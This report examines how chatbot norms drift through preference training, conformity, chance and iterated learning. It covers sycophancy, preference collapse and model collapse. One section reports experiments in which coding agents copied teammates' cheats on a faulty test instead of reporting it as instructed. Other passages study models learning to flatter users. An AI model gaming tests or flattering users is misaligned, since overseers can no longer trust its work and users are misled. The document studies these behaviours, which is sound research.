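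Much of this agreement is appropriate because users are often right, but it is worrying when they are wrong. When users made moral or interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid, the margin in favour of agreement was 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment it was −2.3, so annotators there slightly preferred disagreement. Even if people rewarded agreement only when it was deserved, a model trained on that data might learn that agreement itself earns reward, much as Meta's model learned to say goodbye.

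Experiments with chatbots that behave differently also find that people prefer sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that participants rated the quality of sycophantic answers 9% higher on average. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

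Users seem to stop rewarding extra agreement beyond some point. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and had about 400 people use it to discuss policy or improve emails. On one benchmark, the ordinary model agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for a version told to put accuracy first and 89.5% for a version told to agree even at the expense of accuracy. People found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the ordinary one, but they didn't rate the most agreeable version significantly better. Each study had only about 50 people per version, so it could have missed a modest difference. Still, if s falls to zero once a model is agreeable enough, the norm will stop there instead of rising to 100%.

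### Whether training on preferences makes models more sycophantic

A preference in the data becomes drift only if training passes it on. Shapira and colleagues tested this with factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made the chosen one more likely to be sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less likely on the others. A model that had gone through reinforcement learning was more sycophantic overall than its predecessor.

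Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found a much smaller effect in three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They measured sycophancy on three benchmarks after each stage of training. Before preference training, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of what it was afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. The average rise in those four was 4.2 percentage points, and the average change across all nine was about a quarter of a point.

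Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure sycophancy. Many tests count how often a model changes its answer when a user objects. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that this count fails to separate the influence of the user's claim from how firmly the model held its original answer, and that later training mostly changes the firmness.

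Yang and colleagues' results are good evidence that preferences are not the main source of sycophancy in these models. They are weaker evidence about a chatbot that a company repeatedly retrains on its users' reactions. Each model went through preference training once, and with s = 0.1 a single round never moves a norm by more than about 2.4 points. Preferred answers in the training data did lean further towards sycophancy than rejected ones in all three model families. Many of the example answers used earlier in training also came from larger models that had learned from human preferences, so some of the initial sycophancy may come from previous rounds of approval. No one has yet published a measurement of sycophancy over many rounds of training on real users' ratings, with a comparison group trained without them, which would settle the matter.

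### The case for user feedback

Even so, companies have good reasons to listen to users. The Meta researchers who ran the heart experiment argued that paid annotators follow the developer's guidelines, and that their judgments may not reflect what ordinary users care about. A person who asked for help with a cover letter knows better than an annotator whether the result sounds right. OpenAI still considers thumbs ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

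The paid crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF favoured agreeable answers about as strongly as the users of Chatbot Arena did, so paid raters are not a neutral standard either. Annotators' preferences can also be hard to predict. Nie and colleagues tested reward models on later batches of annotators' choices from live chats and found an accuracy of 50–55%, barely better than guessing.

Users rate answers to their own questions, a disadvantage that annotators can avoid. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes sycophancy worse, because someone who believes a false claim will tend to prefer an answer that agrees with it. The large margin for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own prompts, is consistent with this. The comparison isn't a clean test, because the datasets also differ in their questions, instructions and models. Users who leave ratings are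 also a small and self-selected group.

A company could reduce this bias and still learn from what users know about their own needs, for instance by having other people judge the answers whenever a user states a disputed belief. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend more representative groups of raters and checks on whether a dataset rewards agreement with false claims. Community Alignment used annotators from several countries in order to study differences in values. Its near balance suggests that the choice of raters and the question they are asked can remove most of the preference for agreement before training begins.

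## How training can exaggerate the majority view

Training can produce a one-sided model even when raters are almost evenly divided. If 51% prefer one answer and 49% prefer another, the trained model can end up giving the majority's answer nearly every time. The closest parallel among people is conformist bias, the disproportionate copying of whatever is common.

### Following the majority of three

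*Model 5* in Mesoudi's tutorial uses Boyd and Richerson's version of conformity, in which each learner looks at three randomly chosen people. If all three hold variant A, the learner adopts A, and if none does, the learner adopts B. If two hold A, an unbiased learner adopts it with probability 2/3 and a conformist with probability 2/3 + D/3, where D is the strength of conformity. If only one holds A, these probabilities are 1/3 and 1/3 − D/3. D ranges from 0 (unbiased copying) to 1 (the learner always follows the majority).

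If a share p of the population holds A, a learner meets three holders of A with probability p³, exactly two with probability 3p²(1 − p), and exactly one with probability 3p(1 − p)². Multiplying each of these by the chance of adopting A and adding the results gives

p′ = p³ + p²(1 − p)(2 + D) + p(1 − p)²(1 − D)

The terms without D add up to p, since unbiased copying leaves the share where it was. What remains simplifies to

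p′ = p + Dp(1 − p)(2p − 1)

A's share, p, stops changing at 0, ½ and 1. The point at ½ is unstable because A gains when p is above it, where 2p − 1 is positive, and loses when p is below it. So whichever variant starts with a majority eventually replaces the other.

*The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences* (Henrich and Boyd, 1998) gives the example of a behaviour that conformity raises from 60% to 65% of a population in one generation. The recursion produces almost the same figure (64.8%) when D = 1, the strongest conformity possible with three people. Weak conformity changes the population far more slowly, especially when it is split nearly evenly. With D = 0.1, a variant that starts at 51% needs about 74 rounds to reach 80%.

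Averages can hide this exaggeration of the majority view. When Mesoudi simulated populations that began evenly split between A and B, strong conformity drove some to all A and others to all B, but the mean across populations stayed near 50%, as it did without conformity. A developer who averages measurements of a norm over many topics could likewise see no change while the model becomes one-sided on each.

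Denton, Liberman and Feldman (2022) proved in *Polychotomous traits and evolution under conformity* that the variant with the largest initial share takes over, even if it starts below a majority, however many variants there are. In their three-person model, a variant grows as long as its share exceeds the chance that two randomly chosen people hold the same variant. If three variants start at 40%, 35% and 25%, that chance is 34.5%, so the 35% variant also grows at first before dying out.

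Evidence that people conform to the majority is mixed. Denton and colleagues cite experiments in which participants conformed, others in which young children did the opposite, and a study of baby names suggesting that parents have recently avoided common ones. A chatbot can exaggerate a majority view even if its users are not conformists, because the training method can cause the exaggeration.

### From 60% of raters to 98% of answers

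The rule that reward models usually use to link score gaps to raters' choices is called the Bradley–Terry model. If a share q of raters prefers A to B, the reward gap that fits their choices is

Δr = ln(q/(1 − q))

Reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength β ideally multiplies the odds of A by exp(Δr/β). If the reference model is even-handed, giving A and B equally often, the trained model's odds become

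p/(1 − p) = (q/(1 − q))^(1/β)

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove this result for reinforcement learning and direct preference optimization. The model copies the raters' proportions when β = 1 and exaggerates the majority's share when β is lower. Slocum and colleagues put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1. The table shows the share of answers that an ideally trained model would give to A.

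| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 54% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 84% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.6% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

The strongest conformity possible in Boyd and Richerson's three-person model affects a 60% majority about as much as β = 0.67 does. Ordinary settings in AI training therefore imply much stronger conformity than that model allows.

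In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024), Xiao, Li and colleagues named the extreme form of this exaggeration "preference collapse". They cited earlier findings that models often put more than 99% of their probability on the dominant opinion, and argued that better reward models would not solve the problem. Even a reward model that captured a 51–49 split perfectly would score the majority's answer slightly higher, and a model trained only to maximise its score would give that answer every time.

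Researchers disagree about why training reduces variety. Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss to the penalty, whereas *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximising average reward and treats the penalty as counteracting it. The formula is compatible with both views. The penalty helps, because without it variety would collapse completely. But a single number, β, controls both how much variety survives and how closely the model stays to its reference. Slocum and colleagues split the penalty into two parts so that a developer can set them separately.

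### Which majority the model follows

Learners in the conformist recursion exaggerate whatever is common among the people they copy, whereas the model in the formula above exaggerates what most raters prefer, which may be rare in its own answers. Over several rounds, this acts as a content bias. Suppose that 60% of raters always prefer A to B, that β = 1, and that the first reference gives A and B equally often. If each new version serves as the reference for the next, the model gives A 60% of the time after one round, 69% after two and 77% after three. Setting β to 1 therefore preserves the raters' proportions only in the first round. If the company used the original reference in every round, the share would stay at 60%.

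A lopsided reference model can also outweigh the raters. Suppose it gives A 90% of the time, but only 40% of raters prefer A. After training with β = 1, the model still gives A 86% of the time. This falls to 64% with β = 0.25 and 14% with β = 0.1. A strong penalty therefore preserves the reference model's majority, while a weak one lets training exaggerate the raters' majority.

Lopsided reference models seem to be common. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from two small models, the reference model often gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability, perhaps because the answers differed in length. As a result, standard training failed to match the reward model's preferences even with β = 1.

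For a model to exaggerate its own most common answers, raters have to like answers because they are common. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, found signs that they do. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had judged equally correct and used a base model, one trained only to predict text, to measure how typical each answer was. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. Zhang and colleagues describe this by adding α ln π_ref(y) to the reward, where π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability of answer y and α is the strength of the preference for typical text. Among equally good answers, the ideal trained model then has probabilities

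π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ, with γ = 1 + α/β

This is very close to true conformity. If γ = 2 and each version becomes the next reference, a variant that starts at 60% rises to 69%, 84% and 96% over three rounds, and one that starts at 40% falls to 4%. The resting points are again 0, ½ and 1. If raters have no such preference, equally good answers keep their relative shares (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*), and training acts as unbiased copying.

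The size of γ in practice is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues estimated α at about 0.6, but they used the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. The two scales differ, so combining their α with a company's β would give a misleadingly precise forecast.

AI judges also favour predictable text. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports that training after the base stage makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes how much the model favours predictable writing as a judge. This is mildly reassuring for companies that replace human raters with models, because it suggests that α would not grow with every round.

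### What real training changes

The percentages above assume that training reaches its ideal solution, but developers usually stop earlier. Xiao and colleagues note that stopping early reduces the bias without removing it, because the model is still moving towards a distorted target. A run with β = 0.01 might stop at 70% or at 95%, and an outsider can't work out the figure from β alone.

The formula also treats each prompt separately, whereas a real model uses the same parameters for all of them. Training on what the majority prefers for one topic can therefore change the model's answers on another, where most people prefer something else. For example, if most raters want short answers to factual questions, the model may also become terse when giving advice, even if most people asking for advice want detail.

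Raters are also noisy. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) measured agreement between single raters of text at 0.24, where 1 is perfect, and concluded that good reliability would take about nine times as many ratings. Random errors pull q towards 50% and narrow the reward gap. If half the ratings were coin tosses, a true 60% majority would appear as 55%, and with β = 0.1 the ideal model would give the majority's answer 88% of the time instead of 98%.

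The best argument for exaggerating the majority view is that raters make mistakes. If all raters want the same thing but often misjudge which answer provides it, the majority is probably right, and a model that followed the minority 40% of the time would be reproducing mistakes. Slocum and colleagues make this point about the HH-RLHF dataset, where raters disagreed 37% of the time and much of the disagreement may be random. Henrich and Boyd defend human conformity on similar grounds. In their simulations, common behaviours tended to suit the environment, so a tendency to copy them evolved under a wide range of conditions.

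The argument fails where people really want different things, and the ratings may not show whether they do. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that pairwise choices from a divided population can look exactly like choices from people who don't care. An even split between blunt and gentle feedback could mean that half the raters strongly prefer each, or that everyone chose at random. Asking the same people to rate several similar pairs would help to distinguish these cases, which a single thumbs-up from each person cannot do.

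### When a preferred answer is too rare to spread

Content bias and conformity can pull in opposite directions. Adding the content-bias term from *Model 3* to the conformist recursion gives

p′ = p + p(1 − p)[s + D(2p − 1)]

where s is the advantage that A has because of its content. (This is a simplified calculation. *Model 5* sets the combination as an exercise in which content bias acts before conformity, which would give slightly different numbers.) If s is smaller than D, the bracket is zero at

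p = ½(1 − s/D)

A spreads if it starts above this threshold but dies out if it starts below, even though people prefer A. If s is larger than D, there is no threshold and A spreads from any starting point.

Under content bias alone, flattery with s = 0.1 would spread even from 1% of answers. Conformity of D = 0.2 creates a threshold of 25%, so flattery that starts at 1% disappears. But if an unrelated update raised it to 30%, it would keep spreading without further updates of that kind. The same applies to improvements. If users slightly prefer frank answers but the model rarely gives them, a small correction may fade over the following rounds, while one large enough to take frankness past the threshold could last without further correction.

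Zhang and colleagues' formula also implies a threshold. If A's real advantage in reward is Δr, and each variant is treated as a single answer, A's share grows only when ln(p/(1 − p)) is greater than −Δr/α. If the advantage is half the size of α, p must be above about 38%. The penalty β does not appear in this condition, so strengthening the penalty slows the movement but does not change the threshold.

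### How much variety models lose

Preference training seems to reduce the variety of a model's answers, though often less than earlier stages do. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed three versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, through their training. They generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The figures below are the changes at each stage in percentage points, with the base model's variety set at 100%.

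| Version | Learning from example answers | Direct preference optimization | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

Think learned to reason from examples written by only two other models, which probably explains its large early loss of variety. Instruct started from Think, and training on examples from more sources restored a median of 40% of the lost variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also found that fine-tuning can increase or reduce variety, depending on the model and the data. So a company that sees variety falling should check its example answers before it blames its raters.

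In a larger model, preference training had a clearer effect. Zhang and colleagues asked successive versions of the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 to continue poems. The variety of the results, scored from 0 to 100%, fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after training on examples, and preference training then cut it by about half, to 10.8%. But when the researchers asked the final model for several poems together with their probabilities, the score was around 30%, which suggests that a model's default answers can be far more uniform than the answers it is able to give.

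Losing variety is not always harmful. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the drop in variety came from losing wrong answers and how much came from narrowing among correct ones. Narrowing accounted for 83% of the drop in a test of following instructions but only 38% in a programming test. In creative writing, both Instruct and Think lost about 63% of the base model's variety, yet a judge model chose their stories more than 97% of the time.

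Contested questions matter most for norms. On PRISM, a dataset used to test whether models impose a single perspective on such questions, Think's answers lost 78% of their variety in meaning. Yet they contradicted one another more often than they agreed, whereas Instruct's answers became more uniform in wording and stance. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether Think's contradictions reflected a real range of views or incoherence. Similar wording is therefore an unreliable measure of p, which depends on the position an answer takes.

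Similarity between companies' models is also hard to measure. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to open-ended questions and found that the 50 most similar answers to a question came from about eight models on average. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the original paper used answers to unrelated prompts as its baseline, and any two answers to the same question will be more alike than those. They still found some excess similarity with a stricter comparison, but left open whether the "hivemind" is real.

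All this evidence fits the amplification formula, but none of it tests the formula closely. A closer test would measure what share of raters prefers each position, train a model on their choices with a known β, and count how often the model then takes each position. The Olmo results don't provide such a test, partly because some of the preference pairs came from AI judges. The prediction that training exaggerates the majority view is well supported, but the extreme percentages the formula gives for small values of β remain theoretical.

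### Copying between agents without retraining

Models can also copy one another while their weights stay fixed. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments in which AI agents solved programming problems with one faulty test. Correct code failed the test, and agents had instructions to report the problem and not to tailor their code to pass. They could read a record of their teammates' submissions. Of the agents that saw a cheat the system had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

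The results suggest that this behavior is not conformity, although it resembles it. In one experiment, the record showed six teammates, one of whom had cheated, and nothing indicated whether the system had accepted the code. When no honest teammate gave a warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. Unbiased copying would have produced about 13 cheats, and conformist copying even fewer. Adding one accepted cheat to the record raised cheating from 44% to 96% in GPT-5.6 Luna, the OpenAI model used in most of the experiments. Adding two more raised it only to 100%.

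Content bias is a better description, because the cheat was the only code that passed and one example was enough to show agents a method that worked. Agents also copied the same cheat much more often when the record marked it as accepted than when it was marked as rejected. But rejection didn't stop all of them. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Models also differed, with Claude Opus 5.5 reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

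Cheating spread through groups but seldom outlasted the context. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents also cheated on the next problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents who had first seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

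None of this is value drift in itself, because no weights changed. It could become value drift if a company trained its next model on the agents' logs. Copying would have made cheats more common among the candidate answers, and a filter that kept whatever passed the tests would then increase their share again. Vaid leaves open whether cheats that enter a training set in this way would cause lasting misbehaviour.

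## What chance and the model's own leanings add over many rounds

A norm can change even if users like both variants equally. A limited training set may happen to contain more of one variant than the model usually produces, and a model may learn one variant more easily than the other. Each effect is usually small in one round of updates, but both can add up over many rounds.

### How chance removes rare variants

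In the earlier example of unbiased copying, users approved of 200 opinions on business plans, 140 of them flattering. The 140 is an average, and if 70% of the model's replies flatter, a real batch of 200 approved replies might contain 133 flattering ones, or 148. If a new version reproduces the mix in its batch, its flattery rate will be within about three percentage points of 70% roughly two times in three. The next round starts from that new rate, and nothing pulls it back towards 70%.

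Suppose each version copies N randomly chosen examples. Its share p′ then has a variance of p(1 − p)/N. A convenient measure of variety is 2p(1 − p), the chance that two randomly chosen answers show different variants. Its average value after one round is

E[2p′(1 − p′)] = 2p(1 − p)(1 − 1/N)

so variety shrinks on average by a factor of 1 − 1/N each round. With N = 200, half of it has gone after about 138 rounds, and with N = 20 after about 14.

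The tutorial chapter *Unbiased transmission* compares simulated populations of 100 and 10,000 people over 200 generations. In the smaller population, the share of variant A swings widely and sometimes reaches 0 or 100% and stays there. In the larger one, it barely changes. By the formula, an average of about 14% of the variety remains in the smaller population and 98% in the larger.

Chance alone doesn't change a variant's share on average, but it usually eliminates rare variants. A variant's probability of eventually taking over by chance alone equals its current share, so one that starts at 1% dies out 99 times in 100. Even a variant that users prefer can disappear by chance. If one reply in a batch of 200 is flattering and users approve of flattery 10% more often (s = 0.1), flattery still dies out in about 82% of cases. Once flattery makes up a fifth of replies, it almost never dies out.

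For a chatbot, N is roughly the number of independent training examples that bear on the norm, which can be far smaller than the training set. A company might train on a million conversations of which only 200 concern business plans. If those 200 came from 20 people who each asked similar questions repeatedly, N is closer to 20. But models generalise, so praise for a novel may teach flattery as effectively as praise for a business plan, which raises N. Chance therefore matters most for narrow norms, such as the position a model takes on a moral question that few users ask about. Language models also rarely give a variant a probability of exactly zero, so a lost variant may return, especially if the company restarts each round from the same base model.

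### Drifting towards what the learner expects

A learner's own leanings, unlike chance, have a direction. In iterated learning, each learner studies examples from the previous learner and then produces examples for the next one. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where such chains end up. Their learners all start with the same prior, which is the probability they give each possible language before seeing any examples. Each learner updates these probabilities on the examples by Bayes' rule, which gives the posterior, and then chooses a language.

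If learners sample languages in proportion to their posterior probability, the chain converges to the prior, almost regardless of what the first learner knew and how many examples each learner sees. The first learner's examples enter the chain once, whereas every later learner applies the prior again. If learners instead pick the language with the highest posterior probability, the chain tends to exaggerate the prior.

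With two variants, the result depends only on the rates of error in each direction. Let u be the probability that A turns into B in learning, and v the probability that B turns into A. Then

p′ = p(1 − u) + (1 − p)v

which stops changing at

p* = v/(u + v)

Each round multiplies the distance from p* by 1 − u − v. Suppose each round of training turns 1% of flattering replies into frank ones and 3% of frank replies into flattering ones. Flattery then settles at 75%. A model that starts at 10% reaches about 42% after 17 rounds, even though no user prefers flattery and 97% of frank replies stay frank in each round.

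An example from Griffiths and Kalish shows how much the method of choosing a language matters. Suppose two languages agree in half of all situations, each learner sees a single example, 5% of examples contain a mistake, and the prior gives language A a probability of 60%. If learners sample, the probability of A settles at 60%. If they pick the likeliest language, they choose A whenever the example fits both equally well. The chance of switching from B to A (v) is then 52.5%, the chance of switching from A to B (u) is only 2.5%, and the probability of A settles at 95%. Any prior for A between 50% and 95% would give the same result, so a slight leaning can have as much effect as a strong one.

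People behave much as the theory predicts. *Iterated Learning* (2007) describes an experiment in which each participant learned a mathematical relationship from the previous participant's answers. Over successive participants, the answers converged on the relationships people find easiest to learn. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes a similar result for small neural networks. A slight bias towards one class of words for quantity grew over 300 generations, until such words emerged from random starting points.

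Chatbots probably fall between the two kinds of learner. Griffiths and Kalish note that the usual way of training neural networks can be interpreted as picking the most likely hypothesis. A trained chatbot, however, samples its answers. Its prior includes anything that makes one pattern easier to learn than another, from the network's design to the text it first trained on. The theory assumes that this prior stays fixed, which is true if a company restarts from the same base model each round. If the company instead keeps training the latest version, the prior changes along with the norm, and the pull towards one fixed point is probably weaker.

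### Early tests on language models

In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) applied this theory to language models. They proved that learners who share a prior and pick the most likely hypothesis eventually settle on one that the prior favours, unless a filter between rounds rules it out.

Their tests used models that are now old, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku. In one, a model worked out from examples which objects switch on a light, then wrote examples for the next round. The researchers called one object "screen" and added an instruction to turn off the screen after the experiment. The examples didn't settle whether that object switched on the light, yet over the rounds the models became more confident that it did not. In another test, a model invented acronyms after reading 20 examples, only four of which spelled common words. By the end,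 over 90% of its acronyms did, compared with 25% when the researchers passed on only the uncommon ones.

Ren and colleagues also trained a small Llama 2 model repeatedly on preferences between its own answers. The answers kept getting longer, and ended up much longer than after ordinary reinforcement learning. This is weaker evidence for a leaning in the model itself, because a second language model chose the preferred answers and may have been biased toward long ones. The answers lengthened more slowly when that second model was told to prefer concise ones.

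### Model collapse as cultural evolution

Models that train on their predecessors' output tend to lose variety and eventually quality, which researchers call model collapse. Smith, Kirby and colleagues (2024) connected this to cultural evolution in a letter to *Nature*, *Cultural evolution can help to interpret AI model collapse*. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested that connection on LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*. In each of ten rounds, a model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the base model on them. They ran each condition five times.

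Guo and colleagues drew five predictions from the theory. Rare constructions should disappear before common ones, following a curve already known from people. Irregular verbs should become regular. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, should disappear before basic sentence patterns. The distribution of word frequencies should narrow. Finally, the match between meaning and grammar should improve and then deteriorate. They treated this last prediction as the critical test, because ordinary accounts of model collapse predict only a decline.

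The match score measures whether sentences with similar meanings also have similar structures. Human text scores about 0.43. The table gives the results for LLaMA-2.

| Training text | Start | Round 3 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the model's passages | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| All passages, after a start from artificially regular text | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| A random 70% of passages | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
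| The 70% that scored best on language tasks | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.48 |

Guo and colleagues interpret the early rise as learners making language more regular, and the later fall as the text losing distinctions that nothing required it to keep. The last filter prevented most of the fall by selecting passages that answered questions, avoided contradictions and could be summarised faithfully.

All five predictions held by the researchers' measures. After ten rounds, the rarest quarter of constructions kept 32% of its original variety, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. Irregular verb forms fell by 43%, and forms such as "wringed" had appeared by the third round. Some of these results are less distinctive than they look, because frequency predicted fairly well how long a construction survived, and rhetorical questions are rarer than simple sentences. The word-frequency result is also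 hard to interpret, because the measured curve became flatter, which would normally mean that the model used words more evenly.

Chance explains little of the loss. Even among only 500 examples of rare constructions, ten rounds of random copying would remove about 2% of the variety. All five unfiltered runs ended with a match between 0.29 and 0.33, and the artificially regular text led to nearly the same value. This is good evidence of a common pull toward these values, because chance would make repeated runs end at different values.

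However, part of the pull may come from how the text was sampled rather than from what the models had learned. The researchers generated text at a temperature of 0.8, which makes likely words likelier, and excluded the least likely words. Each round therefore favoured whatever was already common, much as conformist bias does. The changes were smaller at a temperature of 1.0 but did not disappear. A company that trains on its chatbot's output may thus shift a norm just through its sampling settings.

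### Retelling without retraining

A quicker way to find a model's leanings is to have it retell a story repeatedly, without changing its weights. Psychologists have long used such transmission chains with people. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, gave stories from five human studies to the January 2023 version of ChatGPT. The model summarised each story, then its own summary, and so on for three steps.

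ChatGPT favoured the same kinds of content as people. It kept more of what was negative, social, threatening or consistent with gender stereotypes, along with certain biologically strange details from invented creation myths. In a story about a flight, for example, it was more likely to keep unpleasant events, such as sitting near a man with a bad cold, than pleasant ones, such as an upgrade to business class. Acerbi and Stubbersfield attribute this to training text in which people had already preserved such content. Most of the change occurred in the first summary, so the bias appeared without many rounds.

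Texts in later chains didn't all drift in the same direction. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) found that texts moved towards characteristic levels of toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length, with a stronger pull on toxicity than on length. *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) ran chains of 100 steps with Gemini 3.0 Flash. Confident and hesitant texts both became moderately confident, and emotional texts became muted, especially where they expressed negative moral emotions. A news article with 26 marked details kept about nine of them, and most of the losses occurred in the first 20 steps. Names tended to survive, while quotations and expressions of doubt disappeared.

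The muted emotion contrasts with ChatGPT's bias toward bad news in 2023. Ghafouri and Ferrara used different texts and asked the model to share the important parts instead of shortening a story, so the newer model may not be the only reason for the difference. Still, we can't assume that today's chatbots share people's biases because an early one did. People who read the relayed texts found them more credible and polished but remembered fewer facts. If users rate polished text higher, learning from their ratings would push the model further in the direction it already leans.

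### What fresh human data changes

Fresh human text pulls a norm towards what people write. Suppose it makes up a share m of each training set, and a share h of it shows variant A. The norm then settles at

p* = [(1 − m)v + mh] / [(1 − m)(u + v) + m]

This gives the following figures for the earlier error rates (u = 1%, v = 3%) and human text that is flattering 20% of the time.

| Fresh human text in each round | Where flattery settles |
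|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| 1% | 64% |
| 10% | 35% |
| 50% | 22% |

A small amount of new human text can do a lot to limit drift because the errors it offsets are also small. It also restores variants that chance has removed. If two examples in every batch of 200 are new human ones, about 80% of the variety in human text survives on average, no matter how many rounds follow.

These calculations agree with research on model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that collapse typically appears within a few generations when too little fresh data enters each round, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes real human data as the standard remedy. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also cites experiments in which models avoided collapse by training on the original human data plus everything generated since.

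Larger training sets can also slow the loss of variety. Chazelle and Wang (2016), in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, proved that slightly but steadily lengthening the training sessions can keep a chain of learners from losing what it was meant to pass on. The formula for chance gives a similar result. If N stays at 1,000, a tenth of the variety is lost after about 105 rounds, but if N grows by 1% a round, about 90% survives indefinitely.

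Users choose among answers the model wrote, so their ratings are not fresh data in this sense, but the ratings can still counteract the model's leanings. In the example where flattery settles at 75%, it would settle at about 29% if users approved of frank replies 10% more often. So a company that stopped training on ratings to prevent drift could allow a different drift to begin.

To limit drift in a norm, fresh human text must also be relevant to that norm. A million encyclopedia articles contain few examples of how to respond to someone's business plan. And if people have begun to write like their chatbots, new human text will limit drift less.

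### From language to values

Most of these experiments measured grammar, facts or style. Griffiths and Kalish's proof isn't limited to these subjects, because it makes no assumption about what the hypotheses describe. *Model 16* in Mesoudi's tutorial notes that researchers have also applied iterated learning to categories of objects and colour terms. A hypothesis could also be a rule such as "reassure people before criticising them", if a model infers it from examples and then writes more examples that follow it.

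A change in a model's language can also be a change in the values it expresses. *Losing our Tail, Again* (Vanmassenhove, 2025) describes an experiment on translation systems in which the French word "présidentes", for female presidents, disappeared under repeated training. The usual loss of rare words had removed a way to mention women.

There are two main reasons for doubt. First, besides a model's old answers, developers train on written principles and safety examples, which may outweigh a small leaning. Second, the theory predicts that a norm will move towards the model's prior but doesn't identify that prior. Researchers could guess that it favours regular verb forms, but they would have to measure it on a contested moral question, where it might turn out to be something the developer wants.

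The closest evidence concerns gender bias. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, had a small Qwen model complete professional biographies and trained it on the results for five rounds. A score for how unequally the model recognised men's and women's professions rose from 13.2 to 19.4. The researchers argue that bias grows before ordinary measures show any damage. That fits the first round, when the score reached 15.8 and general knowledge barely changed. But by the fifth round, accuracy on a knowledge test had fallen from 42% to 32%, so some of the later bias may reflect the model getting worse overall. With another way of generating biographies, the score rose to 18.8 and then fell back to 13.5.

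*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that many biases are growing with each generation of commercial models. This is weak evidence for iterated learning, since companies change the data, the model's size and the training methods at the same time. A direct test would start two chains from opposite norms, retrain the same base model on unrated answers from each chain for several rounds, and repeat the experiment with different random seeds. If all the runs ended near one norm, the cause would be a leaning in the model or its sampling settings, and if they scattered, the cause would be chance.

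## When users also adopt the model's views

People who consult a chatbot every day may come to share some of its views. If the company then trains the next version on their messages and ratings, the new model learns the old one's opinions from them, as if those opinions were fresh evidence of what people think. If users' tastes stayed fixed, only the model would change, but here both change and can end up with views that neither would have reached alone.

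### Counting the same evidence twice

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models the loop as a statistical problem. One chatbot and N − 1 users all try to estimate the same unknown quantity, such as the share of new restaurants that close within a year. In each round, every user makes a noisy observation. A user's private belief is the average of their own observations. Their aggregate belief combines this with the chatbot's latest estimate, which is itself a combination of all the users' aggregate beliefs.

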